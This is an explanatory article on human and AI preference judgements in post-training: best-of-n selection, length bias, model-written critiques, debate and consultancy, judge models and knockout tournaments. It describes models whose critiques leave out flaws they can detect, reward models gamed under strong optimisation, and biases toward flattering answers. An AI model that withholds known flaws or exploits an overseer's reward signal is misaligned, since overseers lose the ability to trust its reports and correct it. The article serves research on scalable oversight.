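People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only learned by imitation. Labellers also gave full marks for overall quality to 45 per cent of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, compared with 23 per cent of the human-written ones. The comparison with imitation is not entirely even, because the labelling took thousands of hours and the researchers could not put the same effort into collecting better summaries to imitate.

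The study also used best-of-n to test the scoring methods. ROUGE, the standard automatic measure at the time, measures how much of its wording a summary shares with a human-written reference. The researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from the imitation model, kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models, and had people compare the selected summaries with the human-written ones. Choosing by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower quality, than choosing by any of the reward models.

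Best-of-n selection is a harder test of a measure than agreement on ordinary pairs, because it tends to pick the candidates that the measure overrates. It also allows a fair comparison of measures on different scales, since it uses only the order of the scores. Agreement on ordinary pairs also favoured the reward models over ROUGE. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57 per cent of pairs from the imitation model, but on only about 50 per cent of pairs from the feedback-trained model, which is no better than chance. The reward models agreed with labellers on 62 per cent of the pairs from the feedback-trained model. However, they too failed under strong enough optimisation, and an early version eventually ranked summaries in roughly the opposite order to people.

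When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward-model score, people judged the results about equally good. But reinforcement learning moved the model further from its starting point. The final trained models diverged from it by 14 and 18 nats, compared with 5.2 for even best-of-512.

### WebGPT, 2021

Nakano and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The models could search the web, follow links and quote passages before writing an answer with references. They first learned by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. The team then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers, and used it both to select answers and for reinforcement learning.

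Selection worked better than reinforcement learning. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same imitation-trained model 68 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for answers from reinforcement learning. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gain from selection was more than twice as large (0.75 against 0.32). Adding reinforcement learning to selection brought little further benefit. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time, which is more than one would expect from imitation alone.

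The authors suggest several possible reasons:

- Selection uses far more computation per question, since the model makes 64 attempts.
- The web is unpredictable. A model that makes many attempts can visit many more sites, and the reward model judges what each attempt found after the fact.
- Most of the reward model's training data came from imitation-trained models and from selection among their answers, so it may have been less reliable on the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produced.
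- Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, and selection doesn't.

Two further explanations concern combining reinforcement learning with selection. Both methods optimize for the same reward model's score, so the second mostly repeats the work of the first, including its errors. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's outputs less varied, so there are fewer distinct candidates to choose from.

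The first reason matters most when choosing between the two methods, because the comparison did not give them equal compute per question. Reinforcement learning gave a smaller gain but needs no extra compute per question. The result is also specific to one reward model and one training set-up from 2021. Nakano and colleagues report that the reinforcement-trained model at first beat the imitation-trained baseline by a wider margin, and that tuning the baseline closed much of the gap.

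### What people still label

People once wrote most of the example answers used in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Lambert's September 2026 edition reports that models now write most of them, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. When a program can check answers, as in much of mathematics, it can also produce comparisons by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one.

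It is less clear how people and models divide the work of comparing general quality. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and a model's less than a cent. Academic studies find that training on models' preferences produces comparably good systems, yet leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders can't tell how much of the choosing people still do, because the laboratories don't publish the proportions. In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, while people still write the test questions and decide the right answers. People also write prompts and difficult tasks for training.

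Some human choices now come from users. OpenAI has sometimes shown ChatGPT users two answers and asked which is better, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and records which one the user picks. Specialist labelling still comes mostly through contractors. A small contract costs around $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches for six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard much of the early batches. The comparisons also become less useful as training changes the model.

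People and models can also share the labelling. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checked several labelling methods against a trusted set of human labels. Models guided by people matched the trusted labels more often than models or people did alone.

### What disagreement means

Recent agreement figures are similar to the older ones. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with one another nearly 80 per cent of the time on 300 pairs of answers. That is somewhat higher than in 2020, but it doesn't show that labelling has improved, because each pair in the newer study came from two different models, which may make the answers easier to tell apart. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65 per cent, for the weakest labellers on two summaries from the same trained model, to about 85 per cent, for the best labellers on easy pairs.

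Models agreed with one another more than 90 per cent of the time in the *TaP* data, though they may share a bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisier than model preferences but less biased. Averaging more labels reduces noise but not a bias that all the labellers share.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that human disagreement can reflect an ambiguous request or a real difference in values, not just noise, and that pooling the labels into one score hides this. Suppose half the labellers always want a brief answer and half always want a detailed one. The fitted reward model then scores both answers equally, as it would if nobody cared about length, even though a user who had stated a preference would have been easy to satisfy.

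*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that a labeller may instead have no settled preference and make one up because the form requires an answer. An operator can test for this by showing the same person the same pairs a few weeks later with the order reversed. If her choices change about half the time, they carry almost no information. If she is consistent but disagrees with her colleagues, the criteria may be unclear or the labellers may want different things.

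Discussion can help separate these cases. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed on about 95 per cent of the comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that many of their disagreements came from oversights or unclear criteria, though people also give way to colleagues. For disagreements that remain, the operator can write the intended preference into the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn irrelevant cues such as formatting, and that specifying the preference for each pair helped prevent this.

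### The preference for length

People's choices can also lean consistently in an unwanted direction. Lambert lists several such biases, including preferences for answers that flatter or agree with the user, certain formatting, and a strong opening. It is an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since she may favour the one that shares her assumptions. Length bias is the easiest to measure.

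Stiennon and colleagues measured their reward model's bias toward longer summaries by having people make small edits that improved a summary. Other people preferred the improved version 84 per cent of the time, and the larger reward model did so 83 per cent of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, the figure fell to 76 per cent for people and 63 per cent for the reward model. People had a modest bias toward length, and the model trained on their choices had a much stronger one.

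To estimate how much of a model's win rate comes from length, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an extra term:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + b ln(L_A/L_B)))).

Here s is the quality of the model that wrote each summary, L is the summary's length, and b is the effect of length. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and gives a length-controlled win rate. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, this lowered the win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 points, to roughly 65 per cent. The correction can go too far, because a longer summary may be better because it covers more of the post.

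A second case shows the value of reading the comparisons as well as correcting for length. Labellers gave the first three sentences of news articles an average score of 6.23 out of 7, and the reference summaries only 5.54. The opening sentences were about 50 per cent longer, and adjusting for length cut their score to 5.68, which removed most of the difference. But the researchers also read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labellers had favoured the opening sentences by 3 points or more. Thirteen of those reference summaries left out a key point and ten contained information that was not in the article, so the labellers had good reasons for their preference in those cases.

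*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends length-controlled evaluation and separate labels for style. These precautions matter more when the operator selects among many candidates. Suppose quality and length vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is quality plus half of length. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates is on average 1.58 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 0.79 above it in length. Choosing on quality alone would give 1.77 for quality. With 64 candidates, the pick is on average 1.05 standard deviations longer than the mean. If the operator then trains on these picks, the next set of candidates starts out longer, and selecting with the same bias adds more length.

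## Giving the person who chooses an assistant

A person comparing two candidates can pick the worse one because she missed a flaw that an assistant could have pointed out. Researchers have mostly tested two forms of this help. In one, a model writes critiques of a candidate and the person decides which are right. In the other, two models debate, each arguing for a different answer. The person still makes the choice, but she can now also choose wrongly because she believed a false claim from the assistant.

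### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise what a passage says about a given topic and to point out flaws in such summaries. They then tested whether the best model's critiques helped labellers.

1. A labeller got a passage of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words and a summary, and had to write down as many flaws in the summary as she could.
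2. The summary came from the model, from a person working honestly, or from a person who had deliberately hidden a flaw in it.
3. In half of the cases the labeller also saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, along with the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was.
4. If she agreed with a critique, she could copy it into her list with one click and then edit it.

With the critiques, labellers found about 50 per cent more flaws in roughly the same time. On the model's own summaries, they found at least one flaw 78 per cent of the time with the critiques and 54 per cent without them. Their average rating fell from 5.6 out of 7 without the critiques to 4.9 with them.

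Labellers who accept false critiques also report more flaws, so these figures alone don't show better judgement. As a check, the writer of each misleading summary had recorded its hidden flaw, and later looked at whether other labellers had found it. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27 per cent of the time alone and 45 per cent with help, with a standard error of 5 points each. The authors also judged the other flaws that labellers reported. They accepted 73 per cent of the reports from labellers working alone and 71 per cent from those with help, so the critiques barely raised the share of false reports.

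Most of the model's critiques were about omissions from a summary. This is encouraging, because omissions are hard to notice from the summary alone. However, the missing facts were all in the passage. The model had the full passage, while labellers were told to read only as much of it as they needed. A critic of a medical literature review would first have to find the missing studies.

Labellers found more flaws when they were given more critiques. In an earlier trial, they found 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case. The team also tried highlighting the quotations that supported each critique, which saved labellers slightly under a minute but didn't help them find more flaws. Highlighting the longest stretch of text that the critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

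The results include some warning signs. Labellers edited only 15 per cent of the critiques they copied, and the largest increase was in the number of minor flaws they found, though they also found more major and critical ones. The case for using critiques also assumes that a critique is easier to judge than the candidate. If so, people should agree more about critiques than about summaries, but agreement was around 75 per cent for both. That might be because the critiques were often about equally good, but the result doesn't support the assumption.

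### Flaws that a model detects but does not mention

An assistant that detects a flaw helps the chooser only if it also describes the flaw. Saunders and colleagues measured the difference between detecting and describing flaws by comparing the quality of the answers that resulted from three abilities, which they called generating, discriminating and critiquing.

Generating is measured by the average quality of a single answer. For discriminating, the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to contain a flaw. For critiquing, the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person rates how serious each critique is, and the answer with the less serious critique is kept. The last two measures are both best-of-n with n = 2, so if discriminating produces better answers than critiquing, the model has information about quality that its critiques leave out. A perfect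 chooser's pick would beat a random answer from the same pair 75 per cent of the time, counting half a win when the two are the same answer.

Both kinds of selection improved on single answers, except on tasks the models could not do at all. For summaries, discriminating worked better than critiquing. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But they also got better at detecting flaws, so the gap was about the same for small and large models. Showing the person eight critiques of each summary narrowed the gap but did not close it.

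The gap matters because choosing by critiques can only penalise flaws that somebody points out. If the model repeatedly makes an error that its critiques never mention, the choices will not discourage it. Training on those choices could then favour answers that are hard to criticise over good answers.

But the gap may overstate how much useful criticism the models left out. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise one labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller's summaries tend to have flaws. This would help it discriminate without giving it a specific flaw to report. The gap also depended on the task. It appeared in a logic puzzle but reversed in six-digit addition and a set of reading questions, where critiquing had an advantage because a program checked whether each critique was true.

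*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a later OpenAI paper, found a case where critiques did better than discrimination. The researchers trained one set of models to tell whether a program contained a planted bug, and another to write critiques. In the tenth of programs on which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, the critic still described the planted bug about 54 per cent of the time. Asking a model for a verdict therefore doesn't reveal everything it can detect either.

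### Critiques of code

The critic in that project was CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. McAleese and colleagues trained it on human choices between critiques, whereas the 2022 models had only imitated critiques that people wrote.

First, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into a program that ChatGPT had written and described the bug as if in a code review. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then compared several critiques of the altered program. Knowing about the bug made the comparisons easier, and contractors agreed with one another more often than they did on unaltered programs. Finally, the team fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the critic to score well on it.

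The critic described substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review, and were allowed to run the code. For errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, other contractors preferred the critic's reviews to the human ones 63 per cent of the time. This second set includes only bugs that a person had already caught, so it can't measure how well the critic finds errors that people tend to miss.

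The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. The longer its list of problems, the more likely it was to include both a real bug and a false one. The team could adjust this with a form of best-of-n applied to the critiques themselves:

1. Make the critic start by quoting a piece of the program, and sample four continuations.
2. Keep the two that the reward model scores highest, and make each continue by quoting another piece.
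3. Repeat for four rounds in total, which gives 28 critiques.
4. Choose the critique with the highest value of the reward-model score plus λ times the number of quoted pieces.

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could not say which value of λ would produce the best training data, because testing each value would have required collecting a separate set of human choices and training a separate model, which was too expensive.

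Contractors improved this trade-off by editing the critic's reviews. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. The edited reviews were about as thorough as the critic's own and had fewer invented bugs, though still more than contractors produced alone. At any given rate of false claims, contractors and critic together were more thorough than the critic alone. Because the contractors mostly removed comments, they did little about bugs the critic had missed.

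The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated flawless answers without critiques, 6 per cent received similarly low ratings. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24 per cent covers only answers the critic had objected to, and those contractors had read its critique. The results still suggest that critiques are useful for deciding which labels to recheck.

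### Finding flaws and choosing well

None of this yet shows that assistance improves choices between candidates. Both OpenAI teams tested that directly, and the results were disappointing.

Saunders and colleagues started with comparisons before turning to flaw-finding. They tested whether critiques would bring one labeller's choices closer to the majority view of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement, while the model's critiques produced only a small one, within the margin of error. Labellers made comparisons faster with help, but the team dropped the experiment because effects took so much more labelling to detect.

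Their appendix gives no deeper explanation, but several are likely. People's critiques were better than the model's, which would explain some of the difference between the two. A critique also changes a choice only if the labeller would otherwise have missed the flaw and the flaw is serious enough to reverse her preference. If help raises accuracy from 75 to 78 per cent, an experiment needs about 3,100 judgements in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For an increase from 27 to 45 per cent, as with the hidden flaws, it needs about 110. The standard of truth was also a problem, because five unassisted people may all miss a flaw, and a labeller who changes her choice because a critique revealed it is then counted as wrong.

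McAleese and colleagues avoided that last problem by using competitive programming tasks, for which tests decide whether a solution works. Contractors saw one solution that passed and one that failed, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running any code. The critiques made no significant difference. The team suspects the critic was at a disadvantage because finding pairs hard enough to challenge people had taken many samples, while the critic got only one attempt at each solution.

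A simple model shows why a critic that catches more flaws can still lead to worse choices. Suppose one candidate has a serious flaw and the other is sound. The critic reports a serious flaw in the first with probability c and in the second with probability f. The chooser believes every report, and tosses a coin when both candidates get a bad report or neither does. She then picks the sound candidate with probability

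c(1 − f) + ½[cf + (1 − c)(1 − f)] = ½ + (c − f)/2.

The chooser's accuracy depends only on the difference between the critic's hit rate, c, and its false-alarm rate, f. A thorough critic with c = 0.8 and f = 0.3 gives 75 per cent accuracy. A cautious one with c = 0.6 and f = 0.05 misses twice as many flaws but gives 77.5 per cent. If the chooser can dismiss half of the thorough critic's false reports while accepting all the true ones, her accuracy rises to 82.5 per cent, so the thorough critic is more useful when people can check what it reports. A person who would be right 80 per cent of the time alone does worse if she simply trusts either critic.

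### Critiques of critiques

If critiques are hard to judge, critiques of those critiques might help. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice exam questions in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. A first-order critic reads two worked answers and writes a critique, which contains an analysis of both and her own answer to the question. A second-order critic reads two of these critiques and the original answers, and a third-order critic reads two second-order critiques and everything before them.

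In the first experiments, people did all the work. On school mathematics, accuracy was 66 per cent for people answering directly, 83 per cent for critics and 91 per cent for second-order critics. But a second-order critique builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much work as five answers. The fair comparison is with a majority vote that takes the same amount of work, which Wen and colleagues also measured. In mathematics, votes reached 82 per cent with five answers and 87 per cent with three critiques. On the other four kinds of question, second-order critics were 0 to 1.6 points more accurate than the better of the two votes, a lead of at most one question out of the 64 of each kind.

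They then had people review Qwen models' work on mathematics and English questions that were too hard for most participants. In 10 of 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the model outputs they reviewed. A third layer didn't reliably help. Accuracy fell between the second and third layers in three of the four combinations of model and subject, for example from 70 to 66 per cent in mathematics with the larger model.

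This experiment did not compare people reviewing models with a vote that took equal effort. It also excluded questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so that its answers would vary. The results therefore don't show how well oversight works on questions the model always gets wrong, which are a severe test because every answer and critique may repeat the same mistake. When models did all the reviewing, critiques mostly failed to improve on the models' first answers.

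### Debate and consultancy

Debate rests on the idea that a false claim is hard to defend against an opponent who gains by exposing it. However, some arguments have flaws that neither the opponent nor the judge (the person who decides) can find. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. In the standard version, the experimenter assigns the model's side at random, so it argues for the correct answer about half the time. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it prefers.

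Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with standard consultancy on 121 factual claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each session took about eleven minutes:

1. The judge marked a claim true or false and stated her confidence.
2. One or two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued with citations to sources.
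3. The judge asked questions, and the argument continued for three rounds in all.
4. The judge gave a final answer with her confidence and reasons.

Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0. The difference was largest for judges with mainstream views, who finished at 71 per cent after debate and 56 per cent after consultancy. Sceptical judges finished at 69 and 64 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

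When a lone consultant argued against the right answer, 51 per cent of the judges who had started with that answer abandoned it. In debates, only 12 to 20 per cent of initially correct judges ended up wrong, depending on how confident they had been at the start.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. But always stating 50 per cent confidence would give 0.25, so even after a debate, the judges' confidence was a weak indicator of whether they were right.

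### When the model is usually right

Assigning sides at random makes consultancy a weak baseline, because anyone who trusts the consultant is wrong half the time. A deployed model usually gives the answer it considers best, and its users often have reason to trust it. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies of this situation.

If the judge sees the model's answer and knows that the model is usually right, three biases can push her towards accepting its mistakes. Confirmation bias is favouring information that supports what one already believes. Automation bias is assuming that a machine is right and paying too little attention to evidence against it. Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer one considered.

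In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They first answered alone, then questioned a model they knew was right most of the time. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. Before the conversation, half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, a setup similar to a one-round debate.

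People were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent of the time after talking to the model, but the model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Those who had read both arguments reached 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the rest, but they did not improve significantly more over their first answers. Reading both arguments did make people defer less to the model. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others. They were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. The group that read both arguments had the worse Brier score, so the effect on confidence was the opposite of what Rahman and colleagues found.

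In the second study, participants searched the web to check long answers from GPT-4, and half the participants also got research guidance from the same model. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

These results look inconsistent with the debate study, but most of the difference could come from how often the model was right. The counts in both papers make it possible to separate the cases:

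| | Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | *Confirmation bias*, first study |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the right side | 49% | 75% |
| People right when the model was right | 84% | about 82% |
| People right when the model was wrong | 37% | about 38% |
| People right overall | 60% | 71% |

People followed the model to almost the same extent in both studies. If q is how often the model is right, Rahman and colleagues' rates imply an overall accuracy of 0.84q + 0.37(1 − q). At q = 0.75 that is 72 per cent, close to the 71 per cent measured in the other study. It reaches debate's 70 per cent when q is about 0.70, and when q is higher, accepting the model's answer every time would be more accurate still. The calculation assumes that people respond to a usually reliable model as they did to one that was right half the time, and that debate accuracy would not change. The second column also includes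 people who read both arguments, and the model sometimes changed its answer during a conversation. Still, the match suggests that debate's large advantage over consultancy arises partly because the consultant is so often given the wrong side.

The judge's own knowledge matters too. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people talking to a model did better than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed their data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. People may have done well by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy will stop working once models know everything their judges know. *Confirmation bias* also reviews a meta-analysis of 106 experiments whose results fit this explanation. People and AI together tended to beat either alone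 when people were better at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Finally, debate probably works best when the debaters can show the judge evidence she lacks. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which non-expert judges answered up to 88 per cent of questions about a text correctly. McAleese and colleagues point out that the judges in that line of work had not read the story. A relevant passage could therefore settle a dispute. But a judge may be unable to tell whether an argument about evidence law is sound even with all the relevant text in front of her.

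### Use in production

The two OpenAI papers on critiques are consistent with the finding in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that no frontier laboratory has documented using methods like these in production. McAleese and colleagues came close to production, because they used programs from ChatGPT's training data, hired from the same pool of contractors, and had contractors recheck training answers with the critic's help. But they did not train a model on assisted choices and test whether it improved. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better labels, and warned that a critic could also add consistent biases. Saunders and colleagues also left training on assisted judgements to later work. The papers cover only one laboratory and date from 2022 and 2024, so they are a limited check on a claim about the whole industry.

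### Running an assisted choice

The person should record a choice before seeing the help, so that the operator can tell how often the assistant corrects people and how often it misleads them. Overall accuracy doesn't show this. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, it fell by only 1.4 points, even though wrong consultants talked half of their initially correct opponents out of the right answer. No experiment described here compared recording a choice first with showing the help first, and an early answer might become an anchor. To check for this, an operator can show the help first in a random share of cases and compare the results.

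The operator should include some candidates with known flaws and some known to be sound, to measure how often assistance reveals a real problem and how often it persuades people of a false one. Both rates affect how accurately people choose, so counting the flaws they find is not enough. The operator can then adjust the number and length of the critiques. Eight critiques worked better than four for finding flaws in summaries, but the best number for choosing between candidates could be smaller if people can't check the critiques' claims.

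Each candidate should get the same amount of criticism. If one gets eight critiques and the other gets two, the first will look worse even if they are equally good. People should also decide separately whether to keep or delete each critique, as the contractors did with CriticGPT's comments. This is easier when the assistant quotes the exact passage or line it objects to, although the evidence from summaries is that quotations save time without revealing more flaws.

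When a model has already given an answer, the operator should compare assisted people with people working alone and with simply accepting the model's answer. Assisted people can easily beat people working alone if the model is good, since they can improve just by deferring to it. If assisted people do no better than simple acceptance, the operator should check how often they are right when the model is wrong, because oversight exists to catch those errors. Showing people arguments for both sides seems to help them catch such errors, but paying them more may not. In the first *Confirmation bias* study, the researchers told some participants that they could earn a £6 bonus if the model they had questioned became more accurate on similar questions by imitating how they questioned it. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on participants' accuracy.

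## Letting a model choose

When there are too many choices for people to make, the operator can have a reward model or a judge model make them instead. A reward model needs recorded choices to learn from, while a judge model can start on a new task once someone has described a good answer.

People still have to write and rank the judge's criteria, just as they would for human labellers. It also helps to give the judge a few example pairs with the right verdict and the reason for it, because "prefer the more accurate answer" doesn't specify whether one small error is worse than a large omission. People then have to check a sample of the verdicts. Letting a model choose makes most sense when this work is small compared with the number of choices, and when a wrong choice does little harm before someone notices it.

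People can control what a judge picks by writing criteria for it, as Guan and Du (2026) found in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*. Their system compares two solutions using several prompts, one for each criterion, and takes a vote. For two mathematics competitions, they added a prompt that favoured concise solutions and gave it three votes. The chosen solutions became 8 to 16 per cent shorter, and at most three fewer were correct in any test.

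### Comparing pairs or grading against a rubric

A judge that compares pairs sees the task, the criteria and both candidates, and answers "A", "B" or "no preference". A judge with a rubric scores one candidate at a time against a list of criteria. For advice about a child's fever, a rubric might give 3 points for naming the symptoms that need a doctor at once, 2 for a correct dose and 1 for plain language. The operator can see from these points why a candidate lost. Because each candidate gets its own score, the operator can also reject the whole set if none reaches 4 points.

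However, scores given one at a time often fail to separate candidates for the same task. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, but picking the top-scoring answer achieved only 21 per cent of a perfect chooser's improvement over a random pick. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help to choose between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27 and 67 per cent of pairs had tied scores. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21 to 61 per cent.

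Guan and Du also found that judges given the same criteria got better results by choosing between two solutions than by approving or rejecting each one. This held in all 15 combinations of generator and task, though some differences were within the margin of error. Choosing can use up to about four times as much input text, because each prompt contains two solutions and the judge sees every pair in both orders.

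Accuracy on pairs overstates how well a judge will do with a larger set. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate when they had to pick a verified piece of work from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with only one. Some drop is inevitable. If a judge were right on 80 per cent of pairs and its errors were independent, it would rank the best of six candidates above all five others only 33 per cent of the time.

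Rubrics also make spot checks harder to interpret. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied systems with a separate checker for each criterion. One checker looked at whether answers to school mathematics problems had the required format. As training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42 to 98 per cent, the probability that this checker would score a successful answer above a failed one fell from 0.92 to 0.51, barely better than chance. The checker still recognised bad formatting almost perfectly, but nearly all the remaining failures had the right format and the wrong mathematics. To test the checker for a single criterion, people need a sample that includes enough answers that break that criterion.

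### AI feedback from written principles

Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, used written principles to train a model to be less harmful. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers in light of a principle, then trained on the rewritten answers. Next it produced pairs of answers, and a judge model picked the answer in each pair that better fitted one of the principles. These choices, together with human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model for reinforcement learning. People no longer had to label which answers were harmful, but they wrote the principles and still judged helpfulness.

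Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that training on tasks a program can't check currently relies substantially on expert labels, model ratings or both. They note that attempts to make model ratings more stable often bring experts back to design rubrics and select data. Cieślak and Łubiński describe a common form of rubric training, in which a system grades each answer on criteria specific to its prompt and combines the scores into one reward. A general principle such as "be honest" then becomes a list of things that an honest answer to that question would include.

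### The knockout tournament

A judge that compares pairs needs a procedure for picking one candidate from many. The knockout tournament is the cheapest in common use.

1. Draw n candidates and pair them at random.
2. Ask the judge K times which candidate in each pair is better. The one with more votes advances, and a coin toss settles a tie.
3. Pair the winners at random and repeat until one candidate is left.

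Every match eliminates one candidate, so the tournament takes n − 1 matches and (n − 1)K comparisons. With n = 16 and K = 5, it takes 15 matches and 75 comparisons over four rounds. Comparing every pair five times would take 600 comparisons.

Suppose the judge is right 70 per cent of the time on each independent comparison between a correct and an incorrect candidate. The correct one wins the match if it gets at least three of the five votes, which has probability

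10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

If only one of the 16 candidates is correct, it has to win four matches in a row, which has a 0.837⁴, or 49 per cent, chance of happening. A random pick would find it 6 per cent of the time. Raising that chance from 49 to 95 per cent takes 29 comparisons per match, or 435 in total.

The odds improve when several candidates are correct, because they can also meet one another. If a share p of the candidates entering a round is correct on average, and a correct candidate beats an incorrect one with probability m, the expected share after the round is

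p² + 2p(1 − p)m.

The first term covers matches between two correct candidates and the second covers mixed matches. With m = 0.837 and p = 0.3, the share rises to 0.44, 0.61, 0.77 and finally 0.89, which is the probability that the winner is correct. With p = 0.05, that probability is 0.32, compared with coverage of 0.56.

These figures assume that the judge's votes are independent. If the judge is instead always right on 70 per cent of pairs and always wrong on the other 30, its average accuracy is the same, but all five votes in a match agree, so repeating the vote doesn't improve accuracy. The lone correct candidate then wins the tournament only 24 per cent of the time.

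Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, proved when a knockout can be made as reliable as one likes. If each candidate is correct with probability p, and the judge is right with probability c > ½ on each comparison, then

P(failure) ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ exp(−2K(c − ½)²).

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. The second bounds the chance that a correct candidate loses in one of the rounds. The bound requires c to exceed one half for every pair of a correct and an incorrect candidate. This assumption is demanding because it fails if even one kind of wrong answer usually beats right ones.

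They also analysed a league, in which each candidate meets several opponents and the one with the best average record wins. A correct candidate can lose to one persuasive wrong answer and still come first, but the league fails if a wrong answer has the best record. In tests with 16 candidates, giving each one four or five opponents worked about as well as having it play all the others.

A mixture of two models from 2024 answered 45 per cent of graduate-level science questions correctly with one attempt and 55 per cent after a knockout among 64 candidates. A knockout among eight candidates also beat a majority vote among 64, with fewer calls to the models. When Chen, Pan and colleagues kept only the questions on which the judge had seemed better than chance, accuracy in fresh runs rose from 55 to 80 per cent. They suggest that comparison helps most with reasoning, where the judge can set two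 arguments side by side, and least when the model lacks a necessary fact.

Later systems have changed how the votes work. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) takes four votes per match from a critic trained for the purpose. Guan and Du took five votes, each using a prompt with different criteria, and compared this with asking "which is better?" five times. On one mathematics competition, GPT-5.2's answers were right 83 per cent of the time with different criteria and 69 per cent with the repeated question. The judge was GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. In matches between a correct and an incorrect answer, the vote favoured the correct one 78 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the generator and the task.

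Guan and Du also measured how much accuracy a knockout loses by playing so few matches. On a chess task with eight candidates and 80 per cent coverage, the knockout was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when every candidate met every other.

### A tournament that feeds human experts

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses a tournament to rank research hypotheses. A scientist states a goal, components built on Gemini models propose and revise hypotheses, and a ranking component compares them in pairs, sometimes by simulating a debate. Scientists read the results and decide which hypotheses to test. In one early trial, the system proposed existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia. Specialists reviewed the proposals, and the team tested some of the drugs on cells in a laboratory.

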